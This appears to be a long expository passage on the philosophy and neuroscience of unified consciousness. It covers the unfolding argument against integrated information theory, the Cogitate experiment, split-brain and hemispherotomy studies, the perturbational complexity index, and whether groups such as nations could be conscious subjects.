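Another objection is that human evidence could never favour IIT over certain rivals. It starts from a result that IIT's proponents accept: a network without loops can reproduce the behaviour of any network with loops that works in discrete steps. Imagine "unfolding" a looped network into a long chain of layers, each of which does the work of one step. The unfolded network usually needs far more units, but it gives the same outputs. The argument continues:

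1. The unfolded network has a φs of zero, so according to IIT it is not conscious as a whole.
2. It gives the same answers as the original to every question, including questions about what it is experiencing.
3. Experiments on consciousness ultimately rely on reports or other behaviour to establish who is conscious of what.
4. No experiment could therefore confirm that the original is conscious and the unfolded network is not.

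Critics conclude that IIT is either false, if we trust the unfolded network's reports, or untestable, if we don't.

*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* describes three circuits that could open a tollbooth gate after counting eight coins. Each has three units and passes through eight overall states in the same order. Two have a φs of 2 ibits but differ in Φ (21.01 and 3.64), while the third has a φs of zero. Proponents take this to show that, for consciousness, "being is not doing". They apply the same idea to digital computers, which they think could in principle do everything a conscious person does while experiencing nothing, or nothing like what a person experiences.

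One reply is that researchers can examine a system's wiring directly. In people, they can check whether φs, or some stand-in for it, changes as reports of experience change. If it does, they can extend the theory to systems whose reports they have no reason to trust. But all human brains have loops, so evidence from people is equally compatible with a theory on which the loops matter only because of what they enable the brain to do. Extending IIT to unfolded networks therefore requires a further assumption.

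A better reply is that the unfolding argument also applies to many other theories. For example, a network without a global workspace could in principle give the same outputs as a person. Any theory that makes consciousness depend on more than inputs and outputs has to go beyond behavioural evidence. The difficulty remains, but the argument cannot be a reason to reject IIT while keeping a workspace theory that requires a particular internal organisation.

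### Sharp boundaries

Schwitzgebel objects to the sharp boundaries that exclusion creates. Integration comes in degrees, but exclusion makes the existence of a subject depend on which of two overlapping systems scores higher, however small the difference.

In one of the six-unit examples in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, four of the units form a complex with a φs of 0.15 ibits. All six together have a slightly lower φs, so they don't count as a conscious system. If a small change in one connection raised their φs just above 0.15, the six-unit system would become conscious and the four-unit system would stop being conscious, although the network would behave almost exactly as before. If the two values were equal, neither system would be a complex under Marshall and colleagues' procedure, which removes both systems when two overlapping systems tie.

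Similarly, if a person's brain became part of a larger network with a slightly higher φs, the person's own experience would end at that moment. Their behaviour would not need to change, and they might still say they felt fine.

Tononi and his colleagues defend exclusion with the principle that "what exists is what exists the most". They also appeal to the definite borders of experience. A person looking at a bedroom wall experiences the whole scene in front of them, but not the wall behind their head. But definite borders to what an experience includes do not imply that an exact set of neurons is responsible for it. A stronger defence is that gradual changes often have sudden results, as when cooling water freezes. The analogy is imperfect because anyone can see that the water has frozen, while the change from one subject to another might have no visible effect.

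### The Cogitate experiment

Nobody can calculate φs for a human brain. Exact calculations require the effects of every possible state and become impractical at about a dozen units. Researchers have instead tested predictions about where and when brain activity should accompany experience. In the largest such test, proponents of IIT and of workspace theory agreed in advance with neutral researchers on what each theory predicted and which results would count against it. The neutral researchers, the Cogitate Consortium, then collected and analysed the data.

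Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues reported the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Nature, 2025). The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each visible for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds and facing left, right or forward. They watched for a few specified targets, so most pictures required no response. The researchers scanned 120 participants with functional MRI and 102 with magnetoencephalography, which detects the magnetic fields of brain activity. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls.

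| Question | IIT's prediction | Workspace theory's prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is information about the picture? | Mainly in the posterior cortex, with nothing added by the prefrontal cortex | In the prefrontal cortex too | Both areas distinguished faces from objects, but only the posterior cortex clearly distinguished orientations |
| How does the brain maintain the experience? | Posterior activity lasts as long as the picture | Prefrontal ignition when the picture appears and again when it disappears | Some posterior activity lasted, but the predicted second ignition was absent |
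| Which areas interact? | Lasting synchrony within the posterior cortex | Brief synchrony between the prefrontal cortex and areas specialised for faces or objects | The planned measure supported neither prediction |

The most serious failure for workspace theory was the lack of ignition when a picture disappeared. The participants' experience clearly changed at that moment, but none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pattern in the planned analysis. Weak equipment probably doesn't explain this, since the prefrontal cortex responded strongly when pictures appeared and other areas responded when they disappeared. The prefrontal cortex also carried no detectable information about which face or object someone was looking at.

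IIT's main failure was that early visual areas showed no lasting synchrony with areas specialised for faces or objects. Ferrante and colleagues think this directly challenges the claim that a network's connectivity specifies what it experiences. They acknowledge that only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. IIT passed the agreed test for duration, but only 25 of 657 posterior electrodes tracked how long a picture lasted, and information about orientation faded after half a second even while the picture remained visible.

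Another measure, of whether the strength of activity in two areas rose and fell together, gave a different result. It showed brief connections between the prefrontal cortex and the specialised areas, as workspace theory predicts. Connections within the posterior cortex were also brief instead of lasting. This analysis was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the planned one.

The experiment bears only indirectly on whether integration explains unity. Synchrony is a form of functional connectivity, while φs depends on what would happen if someone intervened on the system. An IIT proponent could therefore give up the prediction about synchrony, or even the one about the posterior cortex, and keep the mathematics. The study also compared different contents of experience in participants whose experiences were presumably unified throughout, so it could not show what distinguishes a unified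 experience from a divided one.

### Whether IIT is a scientific theory

In 2023, after the first Cogitate results became public, more than 100 researchers signed an open letter that called IIT pseudoscience. They objected to news reports that presented it as a leading, well-tested theory, and argued that experiments had tested only its peripheral claims. PsyPost's *consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* describes the episode as a low point in an already acrimonious debate.

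The critics are right that the experiments do not test the core of IIT. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematical core of either theory is difficult to test directly, and other theories also predict that the posterior cortex matters. But this problem is not unique to IIT, and "pseudoscience" is a poor description of a theory whose proponents publicly agreed to predictions that could fail, one of which did. Closer To Truth's *critiques of integrated information theory* compares IIT with the multiverse in cosmology, which faces similar criticism, and argues that such criticism does not automatically disqualify a theory. A fairer complaint is that the identity at the centre of IIT has much less support than its precise mathematics might suggest.

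If proponents of IIT respond to every failed prediction by changing the proposed location or timing, and never the core theory, the experiments will gradually stop counting as tests of IIT. Workspace theorists face the same risk. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a later review, notes that these theorists have published their own reading of the Cogitate data. It suggests that the more important lesson is about the measurements, because different theories share some of the failed predictions.

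More tests are under way. The consortium's 2025 timeline, *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (ARC-COGITATE), includes plans for a second experiment using functional MRI and magnetoencephalography. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Tononi and the workspace theorist Lionel Naccache, describes experiments on monkeys and mice. Animal studies can record from individual neurons, which the Cogitate experiment could not do. They can also intervene on the brain, which matters because IIT's claims are ultimately about the results of interventions.

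## What happens to experience when connections are cut or spared

Surgeons who treat severe epilepsy sometimes cut large bundles of nerve fibres to stop seizures from spreading. These operations also show what happens when a human brain loses connections. A callosotomy cuts the corpus callosum, the bundle of 200 to 250 million fibres that joins the two hemispheres, but leaves each hemisphere connected to the body. A hemispherotomy disconnects one hemisphere, or a large part of it, from the rest of the brain and from the body while preserving its blood supply.

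### The classic split-brain findings

Surgeons first performed callosotomies in the 1940s, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Split brain does not lead to split consciousness* (2017). In the 1960s, Roger Sperry and his student Michael Gazzaniga discovered striking effects of the operation by presenting information to one hemisphere at a time. Each hemisphere receives signals from the opposite half of the visual field and the opposite hand, and controls that hand. In most people, only the left hemisphere produces speech.

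*New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025) describes a typical result. With their eyes closed, a patient can name a comb held in the right hand. If the comb is in the left hand, the patient cannot name it but, when asked to use it, will run it through their hair. Neurologists call this kind of failure a disconnection syndrome.

A patient can also fail to combine information from the left and right. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the word "hot" appearing on a patient's left and "dog" on the right. The patient reports seeing only "dog", while the left hand draws a fire. The patient never reports a hot dog. Each word can guide some action, but the two together cannot, so the patient lacks functional unity for them.

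Sperry concluded that these patients behave in many ways as if they had two streams of consciousness, one in each hemisphere. The philosopher Elizabeth Schechter also argues that there are two streams, but that the patient is still one person. Their view depends on treating the right hemisphere's behaviour as a sign of experience. This is reasonable because a hemisphere that recognises a comb and uses it properly does much of what a conscious person does, and being unable to speak is no evidence of being unconscious. But a critic could say that the right hemisphere recognises the comb unconsciously, in which case there would be only one stream.

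### Divided perception with one consciousness

In 2017, Yair Pinto and colleagues agreed that callosotomy divides perception but denied that it creates two conscious perceivers. One of them, Edward de Haan, summarises the evidence in an abstract for *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes* (2026), a Cognitive Neuroscience Society symposium on split brains. As in the classic findings, two patients with a completely severed corpus callosum could not compare pictures shown on opposite sides of the visual field. But they could report that something had appeared anywhere in the field, and they could report its location, orientation and identity well above chance. They did equally well answering with the left hand, with the right hand or in words, even when they were highly confident of their answers.

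If each hemisphere had its own consciousness, the speaking left hemisphere should not have known about pictures on the left. Lukas Volz and Gazzaniga suggest that it learned about them indirectly, through cross-cueing. One hemisphere might, for example, move the eyes or tense a muscle, and the other could detect this and guess the answer. The left hemisphere could easily learn from such a cue that something had appeared, but would have more difficulty learning exactly what the picture was.

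Defenders of cross-cueing need to explain why cues that can carry enough information for a patient to name a picture cannot help the patient compare two pictures. They could answer that a cue carries one simple item at a time. Defenders of a single consciousness need to explain why a subject who experiences both pictures cannot say whether they match. They could answer, as Bayne and Chalmers do about Sperling's letters, that phenomenal unity does not require functional unity.

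New data favour the classic description of the behaviour. At the same symposium, Michael Miller reported that some recent German patients with complete callosotomies had performed a computerised version of Pinto's task while a camera tracked their eyes, because a glance to the side would show the picture to both hemispheres. The patients showed no sign of unified control. This does not prove that Pinto's patients relied on cues or glances, because patients can differ in how their brains adapt.

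The behavioural dispute might therefore be settled before the dispute about experience. *Split-Brain* (de Haan et al., 2020), a joint review by researchers from both sides, concluded that there was not enough evidence to show whether a split-brain patient has one consciousness or two. It added that the answer might be something in between, an idea some philosophers develop as partial unity.

### One centimetre of fibres

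A German patient known as BT provides unusual evidence about how much connection would preserve functional unity, if complete disconnection removes it. His surgeon had meant to cut the whole corpus callosum but stopped because a nearby artery was becoming dangerously congested. About one centimetre of fibres remained in the splenium, the rear end of the bundle.

Anatomists have long thought that different parts of the corpus callosum carry different kinds of information, with the splenium serving vision. Bekir and colleagues therefore expected BT to combine visual information across his hemispheres but to fail at tasks involving touch or language. They compared him with three patients, NR, TJ and LJ, whose surgeons had cut the whole corpus callosum. In each task, the researchers compared trials that one hemisphere could handle alone with trials that were supposed to need both. The table gives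 the number of correct answers on the trials that were supposed to need both.

| Task | BT | NR | TJ | LJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saying how many fingers are visible on the left | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 3 | Not tested |
| Feeling a touch on one hand and showing the matching place on the other | 10 of 10 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 30 | 0 of 3 |
| Naming an object held in the left hand | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 5 |
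| Copying a pattern of blocks with the right hand | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 2 | Not tested |
| Making a gesture with the left hand on spoken command | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 12 | 0 of 3 |

BT showed no disconnection in any task. The other three did in some tasks. TJ's results are the clearest. When she held an object in her left hand, she said she felt nothing, yet she could accurately point to where someone had touched that hand if she answered with the same hand. She could not arrange four blocks into a square with her right hand, and she blamed her eyesight. She then copied most of the patterns easily with her left hand.

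*Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* (Santander, Bekir and colleagues, 2025) examined the brain activity of patients from the same group. According to *A severed brain reveals an astonishing power to reroute communication* (Petrova, 2025), the sample was six adults, four with complete cuts and two with partial cuts. One of the partial patients had kept about 62% of the corpus callosum, and the other, BT, about 10%. The researchers scanned the patients at rest with functional MRI and compared them with 100 healthy adults.

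In the patients with complete cuts, functional connectivity between the hemispheres fell sharply, and networks that normally span both hemispheres were mostly confined to one. In both patients with partial cuts, connectivity looked nearly normal. Even the front parts of BT's hemispheres were synchronised, despite the loss of the fibres directly joining them. Fernandez reports signs of unusual routes running from the front of the brain to the back, where signals may cross through the remaining fibres.

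The front parts of BT's hemispheres had functional connectivity without a direct structural link. A few fibres between two large groups of neurons may matter more than many additional fibres within one group.

### Other explanations for the synchrony

Some of the synchrony might come from shared input. *Splitting the brain* (Santander, Simonson and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report on some of these patients, found that the visual areas of the two hemispheres appeared somewhat connected after a complete callosotomy, but only when the patients' eyes were open. Both hemispheres were presumably responding to the same light. But shared input could not easily explain BT's behaviour, because naming an object in his left hand requires information about it to reach his speech system.

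Connections below the cortex might also help. *Interhemispheric functional connectivity*, a study of callosotomy patients, discusses an older patient who still had coordinated activity in some visual and default mode regions about 40 years after surgery. The patient could also match shapes across the two sides of the visual field. The study suggests that signals cross below the cortex, possibly through the cerebellum.

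Pathways below the cortex probably cannot replace the corpus callosum in general. All four of Bekir's patients had these pathways intact, but only BT showed functional unity in every task. In *Structure-function dependencies in large-scale networks* (2025), Santander, Bekir and colleagues also simulated cutting the corpus callosum in healthy people's brains and found that the remaining links below the cortex could not sustain widespread coordination between the hemispheres.

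### Limits of the callosotomy results

The conclusion about one centimetre of fibres is based on one man. The clinical tests were also short, because patients became tired or frustrated. NR named three of five objects in his left hand, which Bekir and colleagues counted as chance performance because their threshold was four. With five objects, they put the chance of guessing each one correctly at one in five. But if NR did not know what the possible objects were, guessing three correctly would be much less likely. Some information may therefore have passed between his hemispheres, or his right hemisphere may have been able to produce some speech.

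Time since surgery is a more serious problem. Bekir and colleagues first tested BT almost six years after his operation and gave him the full set of tasks more than a year later, but they tested the other three between 6 and 34 months after theirs. BT had both more remaining fibres and more time to adapt, and the comparison does not fully separate the two. Some earlier patients who kept only the splenium had specific deficits when tested within six months of surgery, which suggests that BT's brain may have reorganised. But nobody tested him soon after his operation, so he may never have had a disconnection syndrome.

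The results do not show that fibres at the back of the corpus callosum matter more than fibres at the front. Miller has suggested that unified consciousness may need only a critical section at the back. To test this, researchers would have to compare BT with a patient who kept a similar number of fibres at the front. The clinical tasks might also have missed functions that depend on the front.

Christof Koch, a proponent of IIT, sees the results as support for the theory's prediction that one mind becomes two when a cut passes a critical point. The results fit a critical point somewhere between BT's 10% and zero, but they also fit a steep, gradual loss of unity over the same range. Nobody calculated φs for any patient. A workspace theorist could equally say that BT's remaining fibres let information reach modules on both sides.

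The tasks mainly measured functional unity. BT plausibly has one unified experience, since he behaves as other people do and his hemispheres share information freely. But this is the same kind of evidence that people have about one another. It does not show whether phenomenal unity requires the shared information, or whether TJ's experience divided when the information stopped crossing.

### Awareness and connections between networks

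The callosotomy studies compare different brains, whereas the 2015 experiment by Douglass Godwin, René Marois and colleagues looked at changes in connectivity within the same brain. Twenty-four people lay in a functional MRI scanner and tried to detect a disk that flashed briefly on a screen (Moran, 2015, *Network theory sheds new light on origins of consciousness*). After each trial, they said whether they had seen the disk and how confident they were. The researchers compared trials in which people confidently reported the disk with trials in which they missed it.

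When people saw the disk, activity was stronger in a few brain areas. The researchers also analysed the connections among 264 areas of the cortex and found a wider increase in functional connectivity, including between different networks. Marois concluded that consciousness appears to break down the modularity of these networks. Godwin suggested that communication across networks might explain how sights and sounds become parts of one experience.

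The experiment supports a link between awareness of the disk and wider communication, but it did not test Godwin's explanation of unity. It used a single visual target. When people missed the disk, they were still awake and presumably had a unified experience of the scanner, the screen and their own bodies. The trials therefore differed in whether one more item entered awareness, while the rest of the experience stayed unified.

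The direction of causation is also uncertain. Wider communication might make someone aware of the disk, or awareness might lead the person to think about it and prepare an answer, which would involve more networks. A brief rise in alertness could also improve both detection and coordination between regions.

### The cerebellum

Damage to the cerebellum usually affects coordination, balance and speech far more than it affects whether someone is conscious, even though the cerebellum has about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons and the cerebral cortex has only about 16 billion. This suggests that experience doesn't depend mainly on the number of neurons. In 2014, doctors in China described a 24-year-old woman born without a cerebellum. She walked unsteadily and slurred her words slightly, but she could talk with other people and live a family life.

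The usual explanation is the cerebellum's modular arrangement, in which signals pass mostly in one direction through many similar, parallel circuits. The cortex has many more loops and long-range connections between different regions. The two also differ in their types of neuron and their functions, so the comparison alone cannot show that arrangement is the decisive difference. But it counts strongly against the idea that a large number of neurons is enough for experience.

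A person without a cerebellum can report rich experiences, which shows that those experiences do not require one, but this does not show that an intact cerebellum has no experience of its own. Such an experience would be at least as hard to detect as one in a right hemisphere that could neither speak nor move a hand. Most researchers see no reason to think it exists, but their judgement relies on theories about which neural arrangements matter for experience.

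The woman's case may also make the cerebellum seem more dispensable than it is, because a brain that develops without a structure has years to compensate. Similarly, Bekir and colleagues note that people born without a corpus callosum often lack the disconnection syndrome that follows surgery in adults. In both cases, we can learn less about a structure's usual role from its absence at birth than from its sudden loss.

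### A hemisphere cut off from everything

In a hemispherotomy, surgeons cut one hemisphere's connections with the other hemisphere, the thalamus and the brainstem, mainly to treat children whose severe seizures begin in that hemisphere. The isolated cortex keeps most of its internal wiring, but it receives no information from the senses, except smell in some cases, and it cannot control the body. The patient remains conscious and can report what the connected hemisphere experiences, but no one can get a report from the isolated one. Researchers call a conscious but completely isolated piece of brain an "island of awareness".

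*Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (Colombo, Favaro and colleagues, 2025) reports on ten children who had the operation. Surgeons had isolated a whole hemisphere in seven and a large area at the back and side in the other three. The researchers used electroencephalography (EEG) to record electrical activity through the scalp while the children were awake, both before surgery and about 7 to 35 months afterwards.

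After surgery, slow waves of less than two cycles per second became prominent in the isolated cortex. Colombo and colleagues measured the overall slowing with the spectral exponent, which describes how steeply the strength of brain activity falls as its frequency rises. Earlier research had found that this measure tracks consciousness fairly reliably in sleep, anaesthesia and brain injury. Colombo's team compared the children with 44 others who had fallen asleep during an EEG.

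| Cortex | Closest match in the comparison group |
|---|---|
| Diseased side before surgery | Light sleep |
| Same side after surgery | Between moderate and deep sleep |
| Healthy side, before and after surgery | Wakefulness |

The healthy hemisphere also lost its connections across the midline, yet it stayed awake. Colombo and colleagues therefore attribute the slowing mainly to the loss of signals from below the cortex. Evidence from callosotomy supports this explanation. *Integrity of Corpus Callosum Is Essential for the Cross-Hemispheric Propagation of Sleep Slow Waves* found that cutting the corpus callosum limited the spread of slow waves between the hemispheres but did not allow one hemisphere to sleep while the other stayed awake.

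Activity in the isolated cortex also differed from ordinary sleep. It had no spindles, the brief bursts of faster activity that depend on the thalamus, and its slow waves were smaller and longer than those of sleeping children. Colombo and colleagues conclude that the pattern is consistent with absent or reduced awareness.

Functional MRI gives a different impression. *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness* (Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues, 2020), the first such study, reported that two children's isolated hemispheres still had organised networks. A program trained to classify patients classified the isolated hemispheres' activity as most similar to that of people in a minimally conscious state, who show limited and inconsistent signs of awareness.

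In *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026) scanned 26 people who had had the operation and 24 healthy people to see whether the default mode network was still active. Disease and surgery had damaged many of the isolated hemispheres too much for the analysis, so only eight were usable. In those eight, activity in the rear part of the network still rose and fell with activity in the front part, much as in healthy people. But the usual negative correlations, where other areas become less active as the network becomes more active, were weaker.

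### Why the hemispherotomy studies point in different directions

The findings are compatible because functional MRI is slow, while EEG detects electrical changes within a fraction of a second. Groups of neurons could repeatedly stop firing during slow waves while blood flow in their regions remained correlated over minutes. Colombo and colleagues point out that networks of this kind can persist in deep sleep, under anaesthesia and in coma. Bauer and colleagues cite other studies in which the default mode network broke down when people lost consciousness, so its behaviour in unconscious people may vary.

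Bauer and colleagues regard the network as necessary but not sufficient for consciousness, so finding it in an isolated hemisphere removes one reason to think the hemisphere is unconscious but does not show that it is conscious. They also say that if the hemisphere has experience, the weaker negative correlations suggest a reduced level, which puts the two studies closer together on this point than their headlines imply.

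Slow waves are stronger evidence but do not settle the question either. People woken from deep sleep sometimes report dreams, and people with Angelman syndrome, a rare genetic condition, can be conscious despite prominent slow waves. In Scientific American's *Can a severed brain remain conscious?*, Marcello Massimini, the senior author of the EEG study, says that slow waves are "not watertight" as a sign of unconsciousness.

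Researchers learned what slow waves and the default mode network indicate about experience by studying people who could report it, at the time or afterwards. No isolated hemisphere has ever reported anything, so applying the same signs to one requires assuming that they mean the same thing in a brain with such different connections.

### Testing the cortex with a magnetic pulse

A more direct approach is to stimulate the cortex and see how it responds. Adenauer Casali, Massimini and colleagues introduced the perturbational complexity index (PCI) in 2013 for this purpose. The procedure has four steps:

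1. Send a brief magnetic pulse through the skull to activate one area of the cortex. Repeat it many times.
2. Record the response with EEG and estimate which areas of the cortex responded at each moment.
3. Write 1 for each place and time with a significant response, and 0 for the rest.
4. Measure how far a computer can compress the resulting table of ones and zeros.

A simplified example with three areas and six moments shows why compression is useful.

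| Response to the pulse | Area 1 | Area 2 | Area 3 | How easily it compresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays local | 110000 | 000000 | 000000 | Easily, because it is mostly zeros |
| Spreads uniformly | 110110 | 110110 | 110110 | Easily, because all the areas do the same thing |
| Spreads and varies | 110100 | 011001 | 101110 | Poorly, because each area has to be described separately |

The third response requires both communication between areas and differences in what they do. The index is calculated as follows:

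PCI = c × log₂ L ÷ (L × H)

Here c is the number of distinct patterns the compression method finds, L is the number of entries in the table, and H is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether a randomly chosen entry is 1 or 0. Dividing by H adjusts for overall activity. The result is close to 0 for a very regular response and close to 1 for a random one.

In *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity* (2016), Silvia Casarotto and colleagues tested the PCI on a benchmark group of 150 people, including healthy people and patients with brain injuries who could communicate. Some were awake, some were dreaming or under ketamine and later described experiences, and others reported no experience after deep sleep or anaesthesia. A PCI threshold of 0.31 separated the conscious from the unconscious conditions with 100% accuracy.

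Casarotto and colleagues had chosen the threshold using the benchmark data, so its perfect accuracy on those data was partly due to fitting. When they applied it to other patients, it classified 36 of 38 minimally conscious patients as conscious. Nine of 43 patients who were awake but showed no behavioural signs of awareness also scored above the threshold. Those nine may have been conscious without being able to show it, but no one could check independently.

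Bauer and colleagues suggest measuring the PCI in isolated hemispheres. Slow waves could lower the score because neurons fall silent shortly after responding, which interrupts the chain of activity the pulse starts. A low score would support the view that an isolated hemisphere is unconscious. A high score would be a serious reason to think otherwise, although the benchmark group included no isolated hemispheres.

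IIT inspired the PCI, but the index does not estimate φs, and calculating it does not involve finding the weakest place to cut a system. It also does not measure how many conscious subjects are present. If a pulse produced a complex response in each hemisphere of a split-brain patient, two high scores would be compatible with either one consciousness or two.

### Amount, arrangement, feedback and cortical state

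The total number of connections is a poor guide to unity. BT lost about 90% of his corpus callosum with no detectable loss of functional unity, while an isolated hemisphere keeps a vast number of internal fibres but probably has little or no experience. The remaining tenth of BT's corpus callosum could still contain 20 million fibres, but most of the fibres the surgeon cut were unnecessary for the tasks BT performed.

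The arrangement of connections has better support. BT's remaining fibres joined two halves of the cortex that would otherwise have had only limited routes between them. The cerebellum also suggests that arrangement matters, because it has many more neurons than the cortex but fewer ways for distant parts to interact. The evidence does not show that any one arrangement is required, such as a workspace or a particular region at the back of the brain.

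The evidence for feedback is less direct. The cortex has more loops than the cerebellum, and slow waves disrupt the back-and-forth activity that complex responses need. But the corpus callosum carries signals both ways, so cutting it stops signals in both directions at once. To test whether feedback itself matters, researchers would need to block signals in one direction and leave the other intact, which is more feasible in animals.

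Whether there is experience seems to depend mostly on cortical state. A person's nerve fibres stay in place during dreamless sleep, but the PCI falls and experience apparently stops. Even a complete map of the brain's connections would therefore not be enough to show whether someone is having an experience. An active cortical state does not guarantee functional unity, though, because both hemispheres of a split-brain patient are awake. On current evidence, functional unity needs regions that are active in the right way and a route by which they can affect one another, though this route can be surprisingly narrow.

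## How many subjects a partly connected system contains

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James imagined a hundred feelings packed together as closely as possible. Each would remain the feeling it was, unaware of the others. Any feeling that belonged to the whole group would be a "hundred-and-first feeling". James allowed that a law of nature might create it whenever the other hundred came together, but he thought nobody could deduce it from them. He made the same point with twelve people who each think of one word of a twelve-word sentence. However close together they stand, nobody is conscious of the whole sentence.

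James's argument is a problem for attempts to explain a person's single experience by adding up smaller ones, but it does not show that the smaller ones are absent. A brain could contain many small experiences, with or without an overall one.

### The combination problem

Panpsychists, who place simple experiences at the most basic level of reality, face this problem directly. The philosopher William Seager named it the combination problem in 1995.

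Sam Coleman's argument concerns points of view. He imagines one tiny subject that experiences only red and another that experiences only blue. A larger subject that experienced both would not have the point of view of either, because each tiny subject's point of view contains only one color. Coleman concludes that their points of view could not survive as parts of a larger one. Philip Goff adds that we can coherently imagine all the tiny subjects existing without any larger subject. His argument resembles Chalmers's argument about a physical duplicate of our world in which nobody is conscious, except that it starts from small experiences instead of physical facts.

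Emergentists who deny that neurons or modules have experiences don't have to explain how those experiences combine, but they do have to explain why a connected brain produces one subject rather than none, two or a thousand. Saying that highly connected systems are conscious doesn't explain this, because a brain contains a huge number of such systems. For example, the brain minus any one of its 86 billion neurons is connected almost as well as the whole brain. Someone who thinks experience is weakly emergent has to derive the number of subjects from facts about the neurons, while someone who thinks it is strongly emergent needs psychophysical laws that specify the number. IIT's exclusion rule is an attempt to specify it, with the drawback that the rule imposes sharp boundaries.

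In *Combining Minds* (2019), Luke Roelofs defends combination by rejecting an assumption behind James's argument, that an experience can belong to only one subject. If a car's door has a dent, the car has a dent too, but there is only one dent. Roelofs thinks a whole shares the experiences of its parts in a similar way. If so, the hundred feelings already belong to the group, and no extra feeling is needed. Someone who accepts sharing can also answer Coleman that the tiny subject's experience includes red, but the absence of blue is not part of that experience, so the larger subject can share the red without sharing the absence.

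Sharing alone doesn't unify anything, and Roelofs treats phenomenal unity as a basic relation that can hold between experiences in different parts of a whole. The view is also hard to accept because, as Schwitzgebel and Nelson point out, Roelofs holds that every collection of concrete things, however loosely connected, is a distinct conscious subject. This implies that a brain contains many subjects, so there is no need to explain why it contains only one. We would still need to explain why some collections are unified enough to think and act as one, and the connections between modules could help explain that.

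### Nations as subjects

Ned Block's 1978 paper "Troubles with Functionalism" tests functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by what they do. Block imagined that each of the billion people then living in China had a two-way radio and did the work of one small element of a mind. Together they controlled an artificial body for an hour, and the system had the same functional organisation as a person. Functionalism seems to imply that this system has experiences. Block found that very doubtful and counted the implication against functionalism.

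Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, runs the argument in the other direction. He addresses materialists, who think that a brain is conscious because of how its matter is organised, and argues roughly as follows:

1. Rabbits are conscious, so consciousness does not require much intelligence.
2. Aliens who talked, wrote and philosophised as people do would be conscious, whatever their bodies were like.
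3. Such aliens could have scattered or independently active parts, so a conscious being can be a group.
4. The United States, considered as a thing with people among its parts, has the features that materialists usually cite to explain why brains are conscious.

Two imaginary species support the third step. Supersquids have most of their brain in a thousand detachable limbs, which stay in contact by light signals while they roam the sea. Antheads look like woolly mammoths but have ten million insects instead of neurons, and none of the insects understands what the mammoth says. Schwitzgebel thinks only a prejudice in favour of compact bodies would make someone deny that these creatures are conscious.

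For the fourth step, Schwitzgebel compares the amount of communication within a brain and within the United States. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with about 10³ connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections in total. The United States has about 3 × 10⁸ people, each with about 10⁸ light-sensitive cells per eye. If other people's actions account for one three-hundredth of what those cells detect, the number of links between people is also about 10¹⁴. Schwitzgebel agrees that quantity is not enough, since a huge download is not conscious. He adds that the country pursues goals, responds to threats and monitors itself, for example through a census.

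Andy Clark has suggested that consciousness needs fast, synchronised activity that people in a country can't achieve together. Schwitzgebel replies that this requirement would also exclude slow-thinking aliens who otherwise behaved like us. But a materialist may be willing to exclude them. Both workspace theory and IIT already require a particular internal organisation, and nobody has shown that the United States has a single workspace or is a complex in IIT's sense.

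Chalmers suggested another objection, without endorsing it. The abilities of the United States may come mostly from the abilities of individual Americans and only slightly from the relations between them. In the extreme case, two intelligent people sit inside a robot and discuss what it should do, and it would be odd to say that the robot has a third mind. The objection fits the idea that interconnection is what matters, but it is hard to apply precisely, because much of what a rabbit can do, such as spotting a predator, also depends on the abilities of specialised subsystems.

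### A ban on conscious parts

A simpler way to avoid concluding that nations are conscious is to say that a conscious being cannot have conscious parts. Since Americans are conscious, the United States would not be. The same rule would imply that no module in a conscious brain has experiences of its own. Hilary Putnam, an early functionalist, adopted such a rule for pain so that a swarm of bees would not count as a single creature in pain. IIT's exclusion rule has a similar effect.

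*Kammerer's New Anti-Nesting Principle* (2015) explains why a ban on conscious subjects within other conscious subjects is attractive. People who think that individuals are conscious, but that groups and parts of individuals are not, need to find a structural difference between them. If they can't find one, the ban still gives the answer they want.

Block described an awkward consequence of Putnam's ban on conscious systems with conscious parts. Suppose you inhale tiny conscious creatures, and each takes over the job of part of a neuron in your brain. Your behaviour stays the same and you still say that you are conscious, but the ban implies that you are not. Schwitzgebel objects that the ban is an arbitrary exception to functionalism, because the only reason Putnam gave for it was that he wanted to exclude swarms.

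François Kammerer has proposed a narrower rule, which Schwitzgebel (2016), in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, considers the best defence of a ban he has encountered. Roughly, a larger thing is not conscious if it seems conscious only because some of its parts have conscious thoughts about it. Soldiers and legislators think about the United States, and it could not act as it does if none of them did. The insects in an anthead don't think about the anthead, so it can be conscious under this rule. Someone who has inhaled Block's creatures can also be conscious under it.

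Schwitzgebel's main counterexample is Leo, who unknowingly belongs to a conscious group and processes its video of a deep-sea trench. On Tuesday he learns about the group but carries on as before. On Wednesday he is depressed and keeps working only because he doesn't want the group to lose its view of the trench. His thought about the group is now necessary for his contribution, so Kammerer's rule seems to imply that the group stops seeing the trench. On Thursday he feels better, so the group would see it again, although the video processing never changed. Kammerer could set a stricter standard for what counts as necessary, but if it is too strict, no case will meet it.

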